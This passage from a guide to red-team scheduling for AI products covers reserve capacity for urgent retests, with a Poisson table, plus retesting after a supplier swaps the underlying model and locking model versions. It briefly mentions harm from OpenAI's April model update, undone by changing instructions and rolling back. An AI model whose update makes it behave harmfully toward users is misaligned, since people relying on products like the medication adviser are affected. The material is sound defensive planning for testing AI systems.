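Suppose the invented team gets an average of 12 such triggers a year, each needing two pair-weeks. That comes to 24 pair-weeks, a fifth of its time, or six out of 30 in each quarter. But a reserve equal to the average will often be too small. If the triggers occur independently, the number in a quarter follows a Poisson distribution with an average of three:

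| Reserve each quarter | Urgent tests it covers | Chance that more will be needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 pair-weeks | 3 | 35% |
| 8 pair-weeks | 4 | 18% |
| 10 pair-weeks | 5 | 8% |

The largest reserve would take 40 pair-weeks a year. The high tier takes 48, six random engagements take 24, and the team has set aside 12 for possible catastrophes. The total would be 124, more than the team has. The smallest reserve would leave 12 pair-weeks for everything else, enough for three full engagements.

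The team has more capacity than this sum suggests. Some urgent tests will be of high-tier products, and can replace part of the engagement those products would have had anyway. A high-tier product that hasn't changed since a thorough test last year could get two pair-weeks instead of four. In quiet weeks, the team can also use its reserve for work that is easy to interrupt, such as testing the next medium-tier product on its list. This work should not include the random engagements, because dropping some whenever the team is busy could make the sample unrepresentative.

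Fixed retest dates can also bunch together. Researchers noticed that when a web crawler visits each page on that page's ideal schedule, the total number of visits rises and falls, and the crawler needs enough capacity for the peaks. A red team can avoid this by spreading its planned tests evenly over the year and leaving some slack in each month.

A reasonable reserve can't cover a full retest of every product when a component that many of them share changes. If a supplier replaces the model behind 40 products, spending two pair-weeks on each would take 80 pair-weeks. As with the file connector, the team should test the new model in the product with the widest permissions, then run automated checks on the other 39 and investigate any whose results look worse than before.

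Retesting is much easier if the organisation can choose when to switch model versions. Where the supplier allows it, owners should lock the model version in their settings so that an update doesn't reach every product on the same day. They can then move a few low-risk products first and leave the medication adviser on the old version until the testers have finished. They should also practise switching back. OpenAI reduced much of the harm from its April update within hours by changing the model's instructions, but needed about a day to restore the old version everywhere.
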